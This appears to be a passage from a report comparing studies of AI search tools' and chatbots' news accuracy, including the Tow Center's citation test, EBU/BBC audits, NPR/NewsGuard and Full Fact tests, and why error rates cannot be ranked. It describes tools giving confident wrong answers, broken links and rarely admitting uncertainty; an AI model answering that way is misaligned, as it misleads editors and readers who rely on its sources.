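In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could trace an excerpt to the news article it came from. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how the center's researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They had picked excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original within its first three results.

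The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers and never declined to answer. Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers and more wrong answers than the free versions, because they declined less often.

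Links were often useless as evidence. Grok 3 gave a link that led to an error page in 154 of its 200 answers. Other tools linked to a copy of the article on a site such as Yahoo News, which would mislead an editor counting independent sources.

Some publishers block the programs that AI companies use to read websites, so a few of the tools couldn't have opened certain articles. The correct response in those cases was that the tool couldn't find the article, and the researchers had expected the tools to give it. They ran each query only once, and a second run might have produced a different answer. The test measures whether a tool can find the source of a genuine excerpt. It included no altered or invented quotations, so it doesn't show whether a tool would recognise one, though a tool that names a source for nearly every excerpt would probably name one for a fake too.

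### Results from 2026

The models in all of these tests have since been replaced by newer ones. The EBU said in 2025 that it hoped to repeat its study regularly, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 45% figure, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The same article reports that 10% of respondents to a large Reuters Institute survey now use chatbots for news.

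The smaller tests published in 2026 gave mixed but somewhat better results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv. Russia had in fact shelled it, and all of the chatbots spotted the falsehood, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly corrected the false stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

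This is encouraging, but well-known propaganda is a fairly easy case because fact-checkers have often published a correction that the chatbot can find. A false remark by a town councillor, for example, is unlikely to have a published correction.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots on more everyday subjects, including voter identification and support for asylum seekers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods connected with the more sensitive questions. But some gave outdated rules as current ones, or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Some also answered the same question inconsistently, which the 2025 studies that put each question to a tool only once could not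 have detected.

Inconsistent searching may explain part of the problem. Within hours of the United States capturing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened, which Wired blamed on the date at which the model's training text ended. The Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the attack and got the right answer because it searched the web. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues that the model can't have been retrained so quickly, and that the software had probably wrongly decided not to search the first time. There may also have been more reports to find by the second test. A reporter who uses a chatbot for breaking news should check whether it searched and what it found.

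### Why the rates can't be ranked

The table shows why the percentages do not establish that AI search tools are worse than AI assistants, or that AI assistants are worse than machine-written newspaper articles.

| Study | Task | Unit | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CNET, 2023** | Stories written with an AI tool | Story | Anything the editors chose to correct | 53% |
| **Russell and colleagues** | Published newspaper articles | Article | At least one hallucinated claim | 41% AI-labelled, 5% human-labelled |
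| **Hagar and colleagues** | Questions about supplied documents | Response | At least one statement that the documents don't support | 40% ChatGPT and Gemini, 13% NotebookLM |
| **EBU and BBC** | Common questions about the news | Answer | At least one significant issue, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| **Tow Center** | Identifying an article from an excerpt | Query | Wrong article, publisher or link | Over 60% |

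The definitions differ so much that the same sentence could pass one test and fail another. Hagar and colleagues would count the chatbot's summary that the bus company wastes public money as an error because it omits the mayor's name. The EBU's journalists might mark it down for presenting an opinion as fact. The checkers in the newspaper audit were looking for factual mistakes, so they might well have passed it, particularly if the company does waste money. In the Tow Center's test, the wording wouldn't matter as long as the tool had found the right article.

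The severity of the errors an audit counts matters as much. The EBU's 20% covers only major accuracy problems. Russell and colleagues cite the same study as finding accuracy issues in around 55% of answers, nearly three times as many, presumably because that figure includes minor issues.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. Hagar and colleagues asked for page numbers, while many of the EBU's questions had answers on the front pages. Newspaper articles are longer than most chatbot answers, so they have more chances to contain at least one error, but an editor may have removed some mistakes before publication. The 41% for AI-labelled articles and the 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini are close only by coincidence, since the first is a rate for articles on every subject from high-school sport to the weather and the second comes from 25 responses about TikTok.

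Comparisons within a study are much safer, because the same people applied the same definition to everything. NotebookLM can be compared with Gemini on the TikTok documents, and Gemini with Copilot on the EBU's questions. The BBC also ran a smaller version of the EBU study in February 2025, using the same criteria. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC's study to 37% in the later one. The later study's overall figure of 45% covers a different set of answers, so subtracting it from 51% would understate the assistants' improvement.
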